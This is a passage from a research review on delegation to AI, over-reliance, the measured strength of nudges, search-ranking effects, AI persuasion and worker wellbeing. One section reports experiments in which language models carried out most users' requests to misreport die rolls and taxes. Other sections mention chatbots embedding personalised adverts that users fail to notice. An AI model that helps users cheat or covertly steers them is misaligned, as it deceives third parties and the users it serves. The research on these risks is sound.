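People's willingness to delegate also depends on whether they have already made their own choice. In *When Do Individuals Give Up Agency?* (2022), Dykstra, Exley and Niederle gave participants 18 small investment problems. For each one, they could pay 25 cents to use their own choice or accept another participant's choice for free. People seeing a problem for the first time gave up the choice 55% of the time. Those who had already chosen an investment, which would stand if they paid, did so 31% of the time.

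A third group had already solved each problem but would have to choose again if they kept control. Comparing the three groups, Dykstra and colleagues attributed about a third of the gap to experience and two-thirds to a wish to avoid deciding. The gap between the first two groups persisted even when participants knew that Pat chose at random. People may likewise accept a machine's suggestion because they want to avoid deciding, even if they have little faith in it.

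### Algorithm aversion, and what replaced it

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms outperformed humans. They called this "algorithm aversion", which other researchers often treated as a general dislike of decisions by machines. But in 2018, Dietvorst's team found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output even slightly. A year later, Jennifer Logg and colleagues described cases of "algorithm appreciation", in which people preferred a machine's judgement to a human's.

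A person who refuses to delegate to an algorithm may dislike algorithms or may dislike delegating to anyone, so researchers need to offer a human delegate as well to find out which. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which participants earned money for good decisions and chose separately whether to delegate to an AI agent and to a human agent. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew that the agents performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human.

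Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that apparent aversion to algorithms may come less from distrust of AI than from a general preference for making one's own decisions. If so, a company that advertises its software's accuracy may be addressing the wrong concern. Overconfidence is another possible cause, since people who hear that an agent usually does better can still think they are the exception. Freundt and colleagues' lotteries rule out this explanation, but hiring and forecasting tasks do not, because better decisions earn more in those tasks.

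Three earlier studies in *Rise of the machines* (Candrian and Scherer, 2022) also found that people preferred delegating to an AI over a human, especially when a decision could lead to losses. Explaining how the delegate worked made people more willing to delegate to a human but not to an AI.

Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, asked how much control people would give up for a better outcome. In each of three experiments, about 210 people compared an algorithm with a human expert. The algorithm and the expert each had either a good or a modest expected result, and each either left the final decision to the participant or acted without asking. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

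| Experiment | Preference for the algorithm when its expected result was modest → good | Preference for the algorithm when it acted without asking → left the final say to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 2.57 → 4.97 | 3.49 → 3.99 |
| Investment of a real £1 | 3.07 → 5.11 | No significant change |
| Imagined date | 2.89 → 4.19 | 2.66 → 4.36 |

Schaap and colleagues found that participants had no significant preference for humans over algorithms when investing, and only a slight one when dating. Participants cared more about results than control when investing, but when they imagined a date, control mattered at least as much as results. The researchers suggest that a good result is harder to define in dating and that a bad match is more personal.

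A simpler explanation is the size of the rewards. The good investment returned 21% and the modest one 3%, a sevenfold difference, whereas the two matchmakers were 95% and 75% accurate. Many people would give up a veto for seven times the profit, so the experiments don't show that control matters less in finance in general. They are stronger evidence against a universal aversion to algorithms, because participants had the same information about the human and the machine.

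People may also care what the algorithm is designed to do. In lottery experiments summarised in TWI's *trust in interactions with ai systems*, most people let an algorithm choose for them if it maximised the expected payoff. Clearly fewer did so if it used their earlier choices to predict what they would want, and dissatisfaction with its picks was not the main reason. Recommender systems mostly use the second method.

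### Pricing with and without an override

Delegating to an algorithm is more attractive when people can override it, but those who keep that option can undo what the algorithm was meant to achieve. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) showed both effects in a laboratory market with 300 participants.

Two sellers offered the same product to 60 simulated customers, who would pay up to 4 units and bought from the cheaper seller. If the sellers charged the same price, they split the customers equally. Each pair played for many rounds, and participants played five games with changing partners. A third of the participants set every price themselves. Another third could hand all pricing to an algorithm at the start of each game, but couldn't take it back until the next game. The rest could ask for the algorithm's recommendations and override them in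 any round.

The algorithm had learned to keep prices high. It charged 4 if both sellers had charged 4 in the previous round. If the other seller undercut it, it charged 1 in the next round, and it returned to 4 once both had charged 1. A seller who undercut it with a price of 3 would earn 3 × 60 = 180 in that round. But if both then charged 1, she would earn only 30 in the next round, for a total of 210. If she kept her price at 4, she would earn 120 in each round, for a total of 240.

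Between 45% and 86% of participants adopted the algorithm, depending on the game and on whether they could override it. Averaged over the five games, 82% adopted it when they could override it and 53% when they could not. The 82% figure overstates how much people delegated, because asking for recommendations cost nothing and participants could ignore them. Adoption fell over time in both groups, especially in the group without an override.

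In the first game, the average market price was about 3.2 where sellers could delegate fully, compared with 2.5 where they had no algorithm and 2.1 where they received recommendations. By the fifth game, the sellers without an algorithm had learned to cooperate, and their average price had risen to 3.1. The average was 2.7 with full delegation and 2.2 with recommendations. Sellers undercut one another, which triggered the algorithm's low prices. Those receiving recommendations tended to lower their prices when the algorithm recommended it, but often failed to raise them again when it recommended higher prices.

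Sellers therefore lost money by overriding the recommendations, and their customers saved some. This is mildly reassuring for regulators who worry that pricing algorithms will collude. However, a participant with one product and six possible prices can reconsider every recommendation, while a hotel manager with hundreds of rooms and dates might accept most of them.

### Handing over a moral decision

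In studies of hypothetical dilemmas, people tend to say that machines should not make moral decisions. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) tested whether people still think so when the decision is theirs. Across two experiments, 5,639 participants chose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children. In the groups where the decision was real, the researchers paid the donation for one in ten participants.

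Instead of deciding themselves, participants could leave the decision to an AI or, in other groups, to another participant. They were told nothing about how their delegate would decide, and those who delegated would not find out the result. In the first experiment, mostly with students, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the human. In the second, with representative German and American samples, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Most people decided for themselves, but participants overall were more willing to delegate to an AI than to a person.

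Hüholt and Szech argue that people use the AI to shift responsibility and justify this by persuading themselves that it is good at moral decisions. In the second experiment, the donation was real for some participants and hypothetical for others. Making it real raised delegation to the AI from 25.9% to 29.7%, but lowered delegation to a human from 20.7% to 15.9%. It also raised ratings of AI's moral ability from 2.63 to 2.81 on a five-point scale, but only among people who could delegate to an AI. The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, so existing opinions about AI are unlikely to explain these differences.

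The effects are small, however, and people gave other reasons. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, and 19% said they wanted to pass on responsibility. Among those who delegated to a human, 4% said the human would make a better decision, and 44% said they wanted to pass on responsibility. The belief in the AI's judgement may be an excuse, as Hüholt and Szech suspect, or it may be sincere. Either way, it had little basis, because the AI was trained to imitate participants who had made the decision themselves.

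Participants were about as likely to delegate to the AI when choosing which of two donations to destroy (16.2%) as when choosing which to give (17.7%). Candrian and Scherer, by contrast, found that losses made AI delegates especially attractive. The results may differ because the losses here fell on strangers.

People may also delegate so that they can profit from dishonesty without having to ask for it explicitly. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had 597 Americans report ten die rolls for a bonus of one cent per point, so participants could earn more by reporting higher numbers. One group reported the rolls themselves, and three groups instructed a program to report them.

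| How participants reported the rolls | What they had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Enter each result | 95% |
| Through rules | State which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Through training data | Choose one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| Through a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

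Someone who cheats through rules has to write an instruction such as "report a six when the die shows a one", while someone using the dial only has to express an interest in profit. A second experiment with 801 people, about half of whom chose to delegate when they had the option, gave nearly the same results.

The dial results may overstate dishonesty, because Köbis and colleagues counted only one of the seven settings as honest. They classed participants who moved the dial one notch towards profit as partial cheats, even if those participants had no clear idea of the consequences. But the main result held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead, and changing the labels on the dial did not remove it. Vague instructions seem to make dishonesty easier, although the size of the fall in honesty, from 50% to 15%, depends partly on the design.

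In a third experiment, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for language models. Participants said about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two kinds of agent. In this task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though refusing lost them money, while the models carried out roughly 60% to 95%.

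Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance most. General reminders about honesty were less effective. The four models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which companies have since replaced, so the compliance rates are out of date. The dial experiment used a much simpler program, so its results don't depend on these models.

Delegation can improve people's behavior as well as worsen it. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found that people cooperated more when they acted through artificial agents in a game about avoiding a shared loss. RC Trust's *when cooperation is handed to an algorithm* describes related research in which delegating seemed to change how participants acted, even though they fully controlled their agents' rules, goals or prompts. Setting a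 policy in advance may lead people to weigh their interests differently from when they make each decision as it arises.

### Wanting control, having it and using it well

Nora's 190 points measure how much she wants control. Whether she has it depends on whether her choice takes effect and, according to the theory of meaningful human control, whether her ability matches her responsibility. To find out whether she uses it well, a researcher has to look at the quality of her decisions, especially when the machine is wrong. The sellers with an override wanted control and had it, but the way they used it reduced their profits.

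People can also use control badly by delegating the wrong cases. In an image-recognition study summarised by the Future Skills Centre, a Canadian organisation, people could choose which images to pass to an AI. In theory, they could have done better than under any other arrangement by keeping the images they were good at and delegating the rest. They did not, even when they tried hard, because they misjudged which images were difficult for them. More freedom to delegate would not help such users unless they also learned where they tended to go wrong.

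To detect over-reliance, researchers need to know what a person would have decided without the machine. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AIs, therefore had participants answer each of 50 prediction tasks before they saw any advice. It could then count how often they kept a correct answer when the AI disagreed. Counting how often people agree with the AI is much less useful, because some of them would have given the same answer without it.

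Suppose the insurance claims handler assesses 50 claims this way, and the AI is right on 40 of them. Her first answers are right on 38, including eight of the ten that the AI gets wrong. After seeing the AI's answers, she switches to them in all but two of the cases where they differ from hers. She ends up with 42 correct decisions, more than she or the AI would have made alone. But she has abandoned six of the eight correct answers that the AI got wrong. Had she kept them, she would have made 48 correct decisions.

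According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people who accept incorrect suggestions often make more wrong decisions than they would have made without AI.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a review of this research, reports that explaining the AI's advice can make people more likely to accept wrong answers. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A link to the one clause that rules out a claim might make checking easy enough for the claims handler, but eight general reasons for refusing it probably would not.

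Another approach is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. This is one type of cognitive forcing function, researchers' term for any interface feature that interrupts automatic acceptance. Other types come after the AI's output. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), some users had to respond to a prompt about the AI's plan before they could assess the result, while others just clicked "Proceed".

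*AI Watchdog* finds that forcing functions reduce over-reliance more reliably than explanations in tasks with a single decision. But in a study of 373 people, three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was clearest among participants who did not enjoy effortful thinking. Showing people only part of the AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with giving no explanation, but worked less well than showing the full solution, perhaps because the full version was easier to check.

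Dykstra and colleagues' investment experiment suggests one reason deciding first might help. People delegated less often when they had already made a choice and it would stand unless they delegated. An interface could copy this by keeping the handler's first answer in place until she actively changes it, instead of replacing it with the AI's. This could also lead her to keep wrong answers, so researchers testing it would need to count both the correct answers she kept and the wrong ones she failed to change.

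Most of this evidence comes from questions with a right answer. A drafted email has no single right answer, so *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* explores measuring overreliance by how closely a user's text resembles the AI's. Similarity shows influence but not necessarily overreliance, because a writer may keep a sentence after reading it carefully and agreeing with it. Overreliance is even harder to measure in long conversations, and *AI Watchdog* found no tests of whether forcing functions protect users from manipulative design in that setting.

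Deciding before seeing the system's answer also takes time, which the claims handler doesn't have. If she had to enter her decision first, she could type "refuse" without opening the file. Her employer would have to give her fewer claims or more hours before anyone could tell from her first answer what she really thought.

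## Experiments on nudges: defaults, ranking and personalisation

How much nudges threaten autonomy depends partly on how strong they are. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on the strength of nudges, but most tested fixed letters, forms and menus, and far fewer experiments tested algorithmic nudges.

### How four common nudges work

An electricity company that wants more customers on its renewable tariff, which costs a little more, could make that tariff the default on its sign-up form. Some customers would keep it because changing it takes effort, others because they take it as the company's recommendation or assume that most people choose it. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) lists seven mechanisms that experiments have linked to defaults. The mechanism matters for autonomy because a customer who follows an apparent recommendation has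 at least considered the tariff, unlike one who never noticed the default.

The company could instead put the renewable tariff first in a list. People tend to read from the top and stop when they find something good enough, and many assume that the best match comes first. A reminder to choose a tariff before Friday draws attention to the choice, so it mainly helps people who would otherwise have forgotten. A social comparison, such as a message that most neighbours have switched, shows customers what is normal and suggests that the tariff can't be too bad. The effects of home energy reports, which compare households' energy use, fade by only 10% to 20% per year once the reports stop, according to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on emotion and self-regulation.

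The same review reports that people are no less susceptible to nudges when they deliberate, which counts against the usual theory that nudges work on fast, automatic thinking. Their susceptibility does depend on whether they already wanted the option being promoted. This is fairly good news for autonomy, but less reassuring for people who had no view beforehand.

### A default worth 40 percentage points

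Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors. 42% agreed to donate when the default was not to be a donor, compared with 82% when the default was to be one. The default made a difference of 40 percentage points, although changing it took only a click.

A third group had to choose without a default, and 79% of them agreed. Compared with this group, agreement was three points higher when the form assumed consent and 37 points lower when it assumed refusal. If people's answers without a default are the best guide to what they want, the form that assumed refusal misrepresented far more people than the one that assumed consent.

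Collins, in *How big is the effect of a nudge?*, calls this research famous and "typically misinterpreted". One easy mistake is to treat a 40-point increase in consent as a 40-point increase in donations, because participants were answering a hypothetical question, and after a real death doctors often consult the family as well.

### Why estimates of the average effect disagree

In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects of nudges from 212 publications and found an average effect of *d* = 0.43, meaning that the averages of people who received a nudge and people who did not differed by 0.43 standard deviations. An effect of this size would put about two-thirds of the nudged group above the average of the other group.

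Later that year, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and reduced the average to 0.04. Publication bias arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that don't. Maier and colleagues combined several models of this bias. Some estimate how much less often statistically insignificant results get published, and others check whether small studies report suspiciously large effects. They gave more weight to models that predicted the data better.

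The corrected average was 0.00 for nudges that provide information and 0.01 for those that help people carry out their intentions, such as reminders. It was 0.12 for changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults, but that evidence was inconclusive. For all nudges together, the data were about as likely if the true average was zero as if it was not, so the paper does not prove that nudges fail, though its title is easy to misread that way. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average rose to 0.11 and the evidence weakly favoured an effect.

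*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) studies publication bias more directly. Two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural research to government services, shared the results of every trial they had run since 2015, published or not. The paper compares 126 of these trials with 26 from academic journals.

| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) number of people receiving each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
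| Average share who took the desired action without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average increase with a nudge | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |

Suppose a letter raises vaccinations by 1.4 percentage points. A trial of the typical academic size can reliably detect only effects of about 6.3 points or more, so it will usually find nothing significant. Occasionally, chance will make the letter look several times as effective as it is, and if journals publish mainly those trials, readers will greatly overestimate the effect. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that academic trials without a significant result had about a one in ten chance of publication. Correcting for this lowered the average effect in academic trials to 3.2 points.

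In the final version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. Academics more often met people face to face or redesigned the choice itself, while the units mostly sent letters and emails. The units could rarely change defaults, and the comparison left out the one trial that did. The 1.4 points are therefore a good estimate of the effect of an official letter, but a poor one for a preselected tariff.

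Some critics think any average effect across nudge studies is meaningless. In *Meaningless Means #1*, Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2022) looked up the studies behind some of the most extreme results in Mertens's data. The largest food effect came from a study in which a cafeteria served bigger portions of pasta and customers ate more of it. Barbara Rolls, who worked on that study, said it had involved no nudge. Another large effect came from a study of text messages reminding teenagers to go to bed. The messages made no significant difference across all 46 participants, but the meta-analysis included only the positive result for the 20 who were white.

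Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) also challenges the corrections. They rely on models in which true effects form a symmetrical bell curve, so an average near zero implies that almost as many nudges backfire as work. But 91% of the published estimates are positive. Researchers may have hidden many failures, or perhaps most nudges do very little and a few do a lot. We can't tell from the published data which explanation is right. Using its own method, Replication Index estimates that the positive effects average 0.37, with a wide margin of error. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that nudges never work, but it is less useful to an official who can't know whether her untested letter will work.

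Newer reviews have not settled the matter. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled earlier meta-analyses of nudges, financial incentives and "boosts", which try to improve people's skills. Hu and colleagues (2025) pooled meta-analyses of nudges alone, and *Emotion Beyond Bias* summarises their results. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed field studies of attempts to encourage climate-friendly behaviour without paying people.

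| Review | What it combined | Average *d* before correction | Average *d* after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maier and colleagues | 447 effects of nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Hu and colleagues | 14 meta-analyses of nudges | 0.27 | 0.29 or about zero, depending on the method |
| Kaiser and colleagues | 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and boosts | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Hardaker and colleagues | 144 effects on environmental behaviour | 0.09 | Zero, or 0.06 with a different set of models |

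Much of the disagreement is about small studies. If they report larger effects because of publication bias, a correction should remove the excess. But small studies may also use stronger nudges, such as a personal conversation, and the correction would then remove part of a real effect. Either way, a typical message probably changes few decisions, and the evidence for large effects is much stronger for defaults.

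### The order of search results

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect*, tested whether the order of search results could change votes. Across five experiments, 4,556 undecided voters read short descriptions of the candidates, said whom they preferred, researched the candidates on a mock search engine and stated their preference again. Everyone could open the same web pages, but some saw pages favouring one candidate first, some saw pages favouring a rival first, and some saw a mixed order.

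In the largest American experiment, 2,100 people researched an Australian election they knew little about. The number supporting the favoured candidate rose by 37.1%, which would mean a rise from 50 people in 100 to about 69. Among 2,150 Indian voters during the real election of 2014, the increase was 10.6%. Because these voters had three candidates to choose from, that amounts to only about three or four people in every 100. One would expect a smaller effect when people already know the candidates and hear about them elsewhere, but a shift of three points could still decide a close election.

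In 2017, Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues repeated the American experiment and found an increase of 39.0%. A warning that the ranking was biased cut the increase to 22.1%, and a more detailed warning cut it to 13.8%. Alternating the results between the candidates eliminated the increase.

Tim Draws and colleagues (2021) got a different result in *This Is Not What We Ordered*. They showed people with mild opinions on debated topics a balanced set of search results and varied how biased the order was. The order did not affect how far people's opinions moved. In an exploratory analysis, people seemed to move towards the majority view among the pages they opened. Ranking may therefore persuade mainly by determining what people read, and have little effect on someone who reads both sides anyway.

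Evidence from hotel bookings fits this explanation. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) used data from the travel site Expedia, which had shown some customers hotels in random order. Customers clicked more on hotels near the top, but once they had clicked on a hotel, its position did not affect whether they booked it. A site that promotes hotels for their commission would then gain mostly by making customers less likely to look at better ones.

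These findings don't show how much real search engines influence elections. Real voters choose their own search terms, discuss politics with relatives, and seldom see a first page of results that favours one candidate throughout, all of which could weaken the effect. But they also search for months rather than 15 minutes, which could strengthen it. Researchers can't ethically settle the question by showing voters biased results before a real election.

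European law treats ranking as a form of recommendation. Fabbri explains in *From Digital Nudging to Users' Self-Determination* that the Digital Services Act covers the order of search results on online platforms and requires platforms to state their main ranking criteria in their terms and conditions. In the 2017 experiment, a warning displayed with the results removed less than half of the effect, so a clause in the terms and conditions probably removes much less of it.

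### Does tailoring add anything?

Karen Yeung's worry about hypernudges, which learn from each person and keep adapting, is more serious if tailoring makes a nudge much stronger. Measuring this requires comparing a tailored message with a good generic one, which many studies don't do. In the survey experiment *Potential of large language model-powered nudges for promoting daily water and energy conservation* (2025), one group saw their usage and a comparison with others. Another group saw the same information plus conservation tips and estimates from a language model, so any advantage for that group could come from getting tips at all rather than from tailoring.

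The best-known result in favour of tailoring has a similar problem. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises an experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025) in which 900 people debated a human or the language model GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human without such information in 64.4% of the debates that had a clear winner. This comparison changes both the persuader and the information available, so the difference can't be attributed to tailoring alone.

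A much larger study suggests that the content of a message matters more than personalisation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and found that personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive, while larger models and further training produced bigger gains. Models told to concentrate on information were 27% more persuasive than those given a basic instruction, and moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) likewise cites research in which AI-written political adverts worked only slightly better when they matched the reader's personality.

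Personalisation can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared charity appeals and found that personalised ones raised more money than generic ones in one of its two studies but not in the other. In both studies, appeals tailored to characteristics the recipient didn't have did worse than generic ones. A company that can't judge its customers' characteristics accurately might therefore do better with generic appeals.

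These experiments mostly tested a single message or conversation. *Is it Time to Better Harness Artificial Intelligence for Improving Lifestyle Behaviours?* describes the closest test of a hypernudge, a trial with more than 13,000 users of Fitbit activity trackers. A program that kept adapting its messages to each user's activity got people to walk 200 to 300 more steps a day than random or fixed messages did. The advantage remained after two months, but it amounts to about three minutes of walking a day.

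AI can also put familiar nudges into the explanations that accompany product recommendations. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), language models wrote explanations that mentioned what other people choose or framed the sustainable option favourably. These explanations still shifted choices. The paper suggests that personalisation may have helped, because each explanation concerned a product that already suited the user. A shopper could easily mistake such an explanation for neutral information about why the product suits her.

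The evidence so far suggests that tailoring a message usually offers at most a modest improvement over a good generic one. This is a weaker effect than Yeung's account might suggest, but a company with years of data from its app and a commercial reason to keep experimenting could learn more than was learned in a two-month trial.

### Telling people about the nudge

Bruns and colleagues combined 23 publications that compared disclosed nudges with hidden ones and found that the disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more, by 0.12 standard deviations. They were testing the philosopher Luc Bovens's 2009 argument that nudges "work best in the dark", which would force designers to choose between honesty and effectiveness.

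These results do not establish that disclosure strengthens nudges. Some corrections for bias reduced the difference to about zero, while another raised it to 0.40. Several of the disclosures also asked participants to help the researchers, and that request may itself have influenced them. About 88% of the results concerned defaults, and only two came from field experiments, where disclosure made almost no difference. The research still counts against Bovens's prediction, at least for defaults with little at stake.

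Disclosure seems to matter more when it gives people a reason to distrust the source. The warnings about biased search results considerably reduced the influence of those results. In an experiment in *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people often failed to notice personalised adverts in a chatbot's replies, but trusted the chatbot less when it disclosed them. By contrast, people learn little they would object to from a note that a charity has preselected a donation.

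People do not seem to feel much less free when they learn of a nudge. Bruns and colleagues found that disclosing a nudge did not significantly affect negative reactions such as a perceived threat to freedom. Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021), in *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, found no clear loss of felt autonomy among people who had received a nudge compared with people who had not. But people who don't notice a default have no reason to report feeling steered by it.

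### Who the average leaves out

Suppose the electricity company's default moves 300 of its 1,000 new customers to the renewable tariff. Perhaps 280 of them had meant to choose it anyway and are glad to be saved the trouble, while the other 20 are behind on their rent and would have refused the extra cost if asked. Or perhaps the numbers are reversed. An experiment that counts sign-ups would measure an effect of 30 percentage points in both cases.

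Most of the trials in these meta-analyses have this limitation, because they measure whether people did what the designer wanted. One of the nudge units' letters encouraged members of the armed forces to re-enrol in a retirement savings plan. Anyone who did so counted as a success, even if they should have paid off an expensive loan first. Even a small average effect can be harmful, since an effect of 1.4 points could consist entirely of people who would have been better off ignoring the letter.

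Researchers could learn more by asking people what they want before the nudge, or by including a group that has to choose without a default, as Johnson and Goldstein did. Even then, a difference between groups shows only the net change. The three extra percentage points of consent under the donor default might mean that three people in 100 agreed who would otherwise have refused, or that ten switched to agreeing and seven switched to refusing. The electricity company could find its 20 reluctant customers by asking everyone again after the first bill.

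## Surveys and case studies of people who work with or under AI

In large surveys, the wellbeing of people who work with AI differs only slightly from that of people who don't, and is sometimes better and sometimes worse. Researchers who look closely at one workplace or occupation often find bigger changes. At one loan company, for example, consultants lost the power to approve loans, and some began altering the information they typed into the system.

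### Germany, Finland and Britain

People who work with AI tend to be better educated and better paid than people who don't, and both advantages usually go with higher job satisfaction. A simple comparison can therefore make AI appear to raise job satisfaction when the people using it were already more satisfied. Researchers call this selection. The German study by Giuntella and colleagues has the best data for dealing with it, because its panel survey interviewed the same people repeatedly between 2000 and 2020.

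Giuntella and colleagues compared changes in wellbeing between occupations more and less exposed to AI, and found no clear harm to job satisfaction or mental health. When they used workers' own reports of working with AI, they found small drops in satisfaction, about the 0.05 standard deviations mentioned earlier. The occupation measure counts some people as exposed who never use AI, and the self-reports could be skewed if people who dislike their jobs are quicker to notice it.

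*AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) uses a 2023 survey of 5,742 Finnish employees. They reported whether their workplace used AI, including chatbots and machine translation, and whether they worked with it themselves. About 9% worked with AI, and another 19% did not but had a workplace that used it. Employees also rated their job satisfaction on a five-point scale and responded to statements such as "I am enthusiastic about my work", which measured work engagement, meaning energy and enthusiasm for the job.

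| Comparison | Difference before adjustment (points) | Difference after adjustment (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction: AI users against people in workplaces without AI | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Work engagement: AI users against people in workplaces without AI | +0.22 | +0.10 |
| Job satisfaction: people who call AI essential to their work against non-users | +0.18 | +0.14 |
| Work engagement: people who call AI essential to their work against non-users | +0.40 | +0.31 |

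After adjustment for age, occupation, education, health, industry and several other differences between people, only the two differences in engagement were statistically significant at the 5% level. Average job satisfaction among AI users could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 standard deviations lower to 0.17 higher than among people in workplaces without AI. A large average loss is therefore unlikely, but a tiny one can't be ruled out.

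Bryson and colleagues also had official records of each person's earnings and months in work since 2010. Adjusting for these records hardly changed the results, even though people with steady, well-paid careers may get both better jobs and newer tools. But people who already love their jobs may volunteer to try new software, which might explain the higher engagement and wouldn't show up in the records. Only 99 people called AI fully essential to their work, too few to study in detail.

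Adjustment can also hide an effect of AI. If the software lets more people work from home, and they like that, comparing only people with the same remote-working arrangements leaves out part of the benefit. Bryson and colleagues suggest that Finland's safety nets and high trust may have softened AI's effects, good and bad. This is plausible, but they would need comparable data from other countries to test it.

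Magdalena Soffia and three colleagues surveyed nearly 5,000 UK workers for the Institute for the Future of Work's *Does technology use impact UK workers' quality of life?* (2024). They measured health-related quality of life (such as mobility, pain and the ability to carry out usual activities) rather than job satisfaction. Workers who more often used laptops, smartphones and messaging tools reported a better quality of life, while those who more often used wearable devices, robots or AI software reported a worse one.

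These are correlations, and the type of job could explain much of them. For example, a warehouse worker who wears a wrist scanner may have a bad back from lifting boxes. In a follow-up study, *From technology exposure to job quality*, Soffia, Leiva-Granados and colleagues (2024) looked for ways the technology itself might matter. They concluded that persistent job insecurity cancelled out many of the potential improvements in job quality, and found little support for the promise that AI would relieve people of routine work.

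How a survey defines AI may also affect its results. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, which covers more than 8,000 employees in 27 European countries, counted exposure to AI systems, to algorithms that allocate work and to automated tracking. Employees with more exposure reported slightly lower life satisfaction and financial security. *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* counted the kinds of task for which employed Americans used AI in 2026. Those who used it for more kinds of task reported slightly higher life satisfaction, by 0.11 standard deviations for each standard deviation of use, after allowing for occupation and remote work. Only the European measure includes software that directs and monitors workers, which could account for the opposite results, though the two studies also differ in many other ways.

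### Why a small average can hide a large effect

The experiments described earlier found clear losses of meaning or of a sense of autonomy when AI left people little to do. Such losses can occur in real jobs without showing up in a national average.

Suppose an insurer has 100 employees who use AI. Ten work with a system that leaves them only one option, and their job satisfaction falls by half a standard deviation. The other 90 use AI to tidy their emails, and their job satisfaction rises by 0.05 standard deviations. The average change is (90 × 0.05 − 10 × 0.5) ÷ 100 = −0.005 standard deviations, which is too small for an ordinary survey to detect.

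The big surveys also mostly measure satisfaction, whereas the clearest losses in the experiments were in meaningfulness. Some of the people who lost most may have quit before they were surveyed.

A less worrying explanation is that the losses fade as people get used to the software. Current surveys can't show whether this is right, because they record whether people use AI but seldom how much it leaves them to decide. A panel survey that measured how much people still decide each year could follow the insurer's ten employees and show whether they recovered or quit.

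This comparison should leave out a much-quoted result from a paper by the economist Aidan Toner-Rodgers about a company with more than 1,000 researchers. The paper reported that teams using AI had produced 44% more new materials, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study*, and that the scientists had become less happy with their work, as Futurism notes. The second finding looked like rare evidence of a large loss of satisfaction in real jobs.

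In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Toner-Rodgers had been a student, disowned the paper. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* states that the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", or in the truth of the research. MIT made this public because the paper was influencing discussion of AI and science, although no journal had published it. The materials scientists' reported unhappiness with working with AI comes from the same paper as the productivity figures, so neither should be cited as evidence.

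### The tasks people would rather keep

AI could make a job better or worse depending on which tasks it takes over. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, asked 202 American workers about 171 tasks they knew well. For each task, the workers answered 33 questions, such as how much freedom they had in doing it, whether it made them happy and whether it helped them build relationships. The researchers then estimated which tasks AI was likely to affect, using an index that matches AI patents to task descriptions.

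To cover more of the economy, Ranjit and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate 10,131 tasks as if it were a worker in each occupation. They compared 3,179 computer-based tasks that AI was likely to affect with 2,349 that it was not likely to affect. The tasks likely to be affected scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom, while the others scored higher on emotional awareness, in-person contact, relationships and social connection. For example, AI is more likely to affect an art director's first sketch of a layout than a counsellor's conversation with a troubled student. If this is right, AI will take over some creative and enjoyable work as well as dull work.

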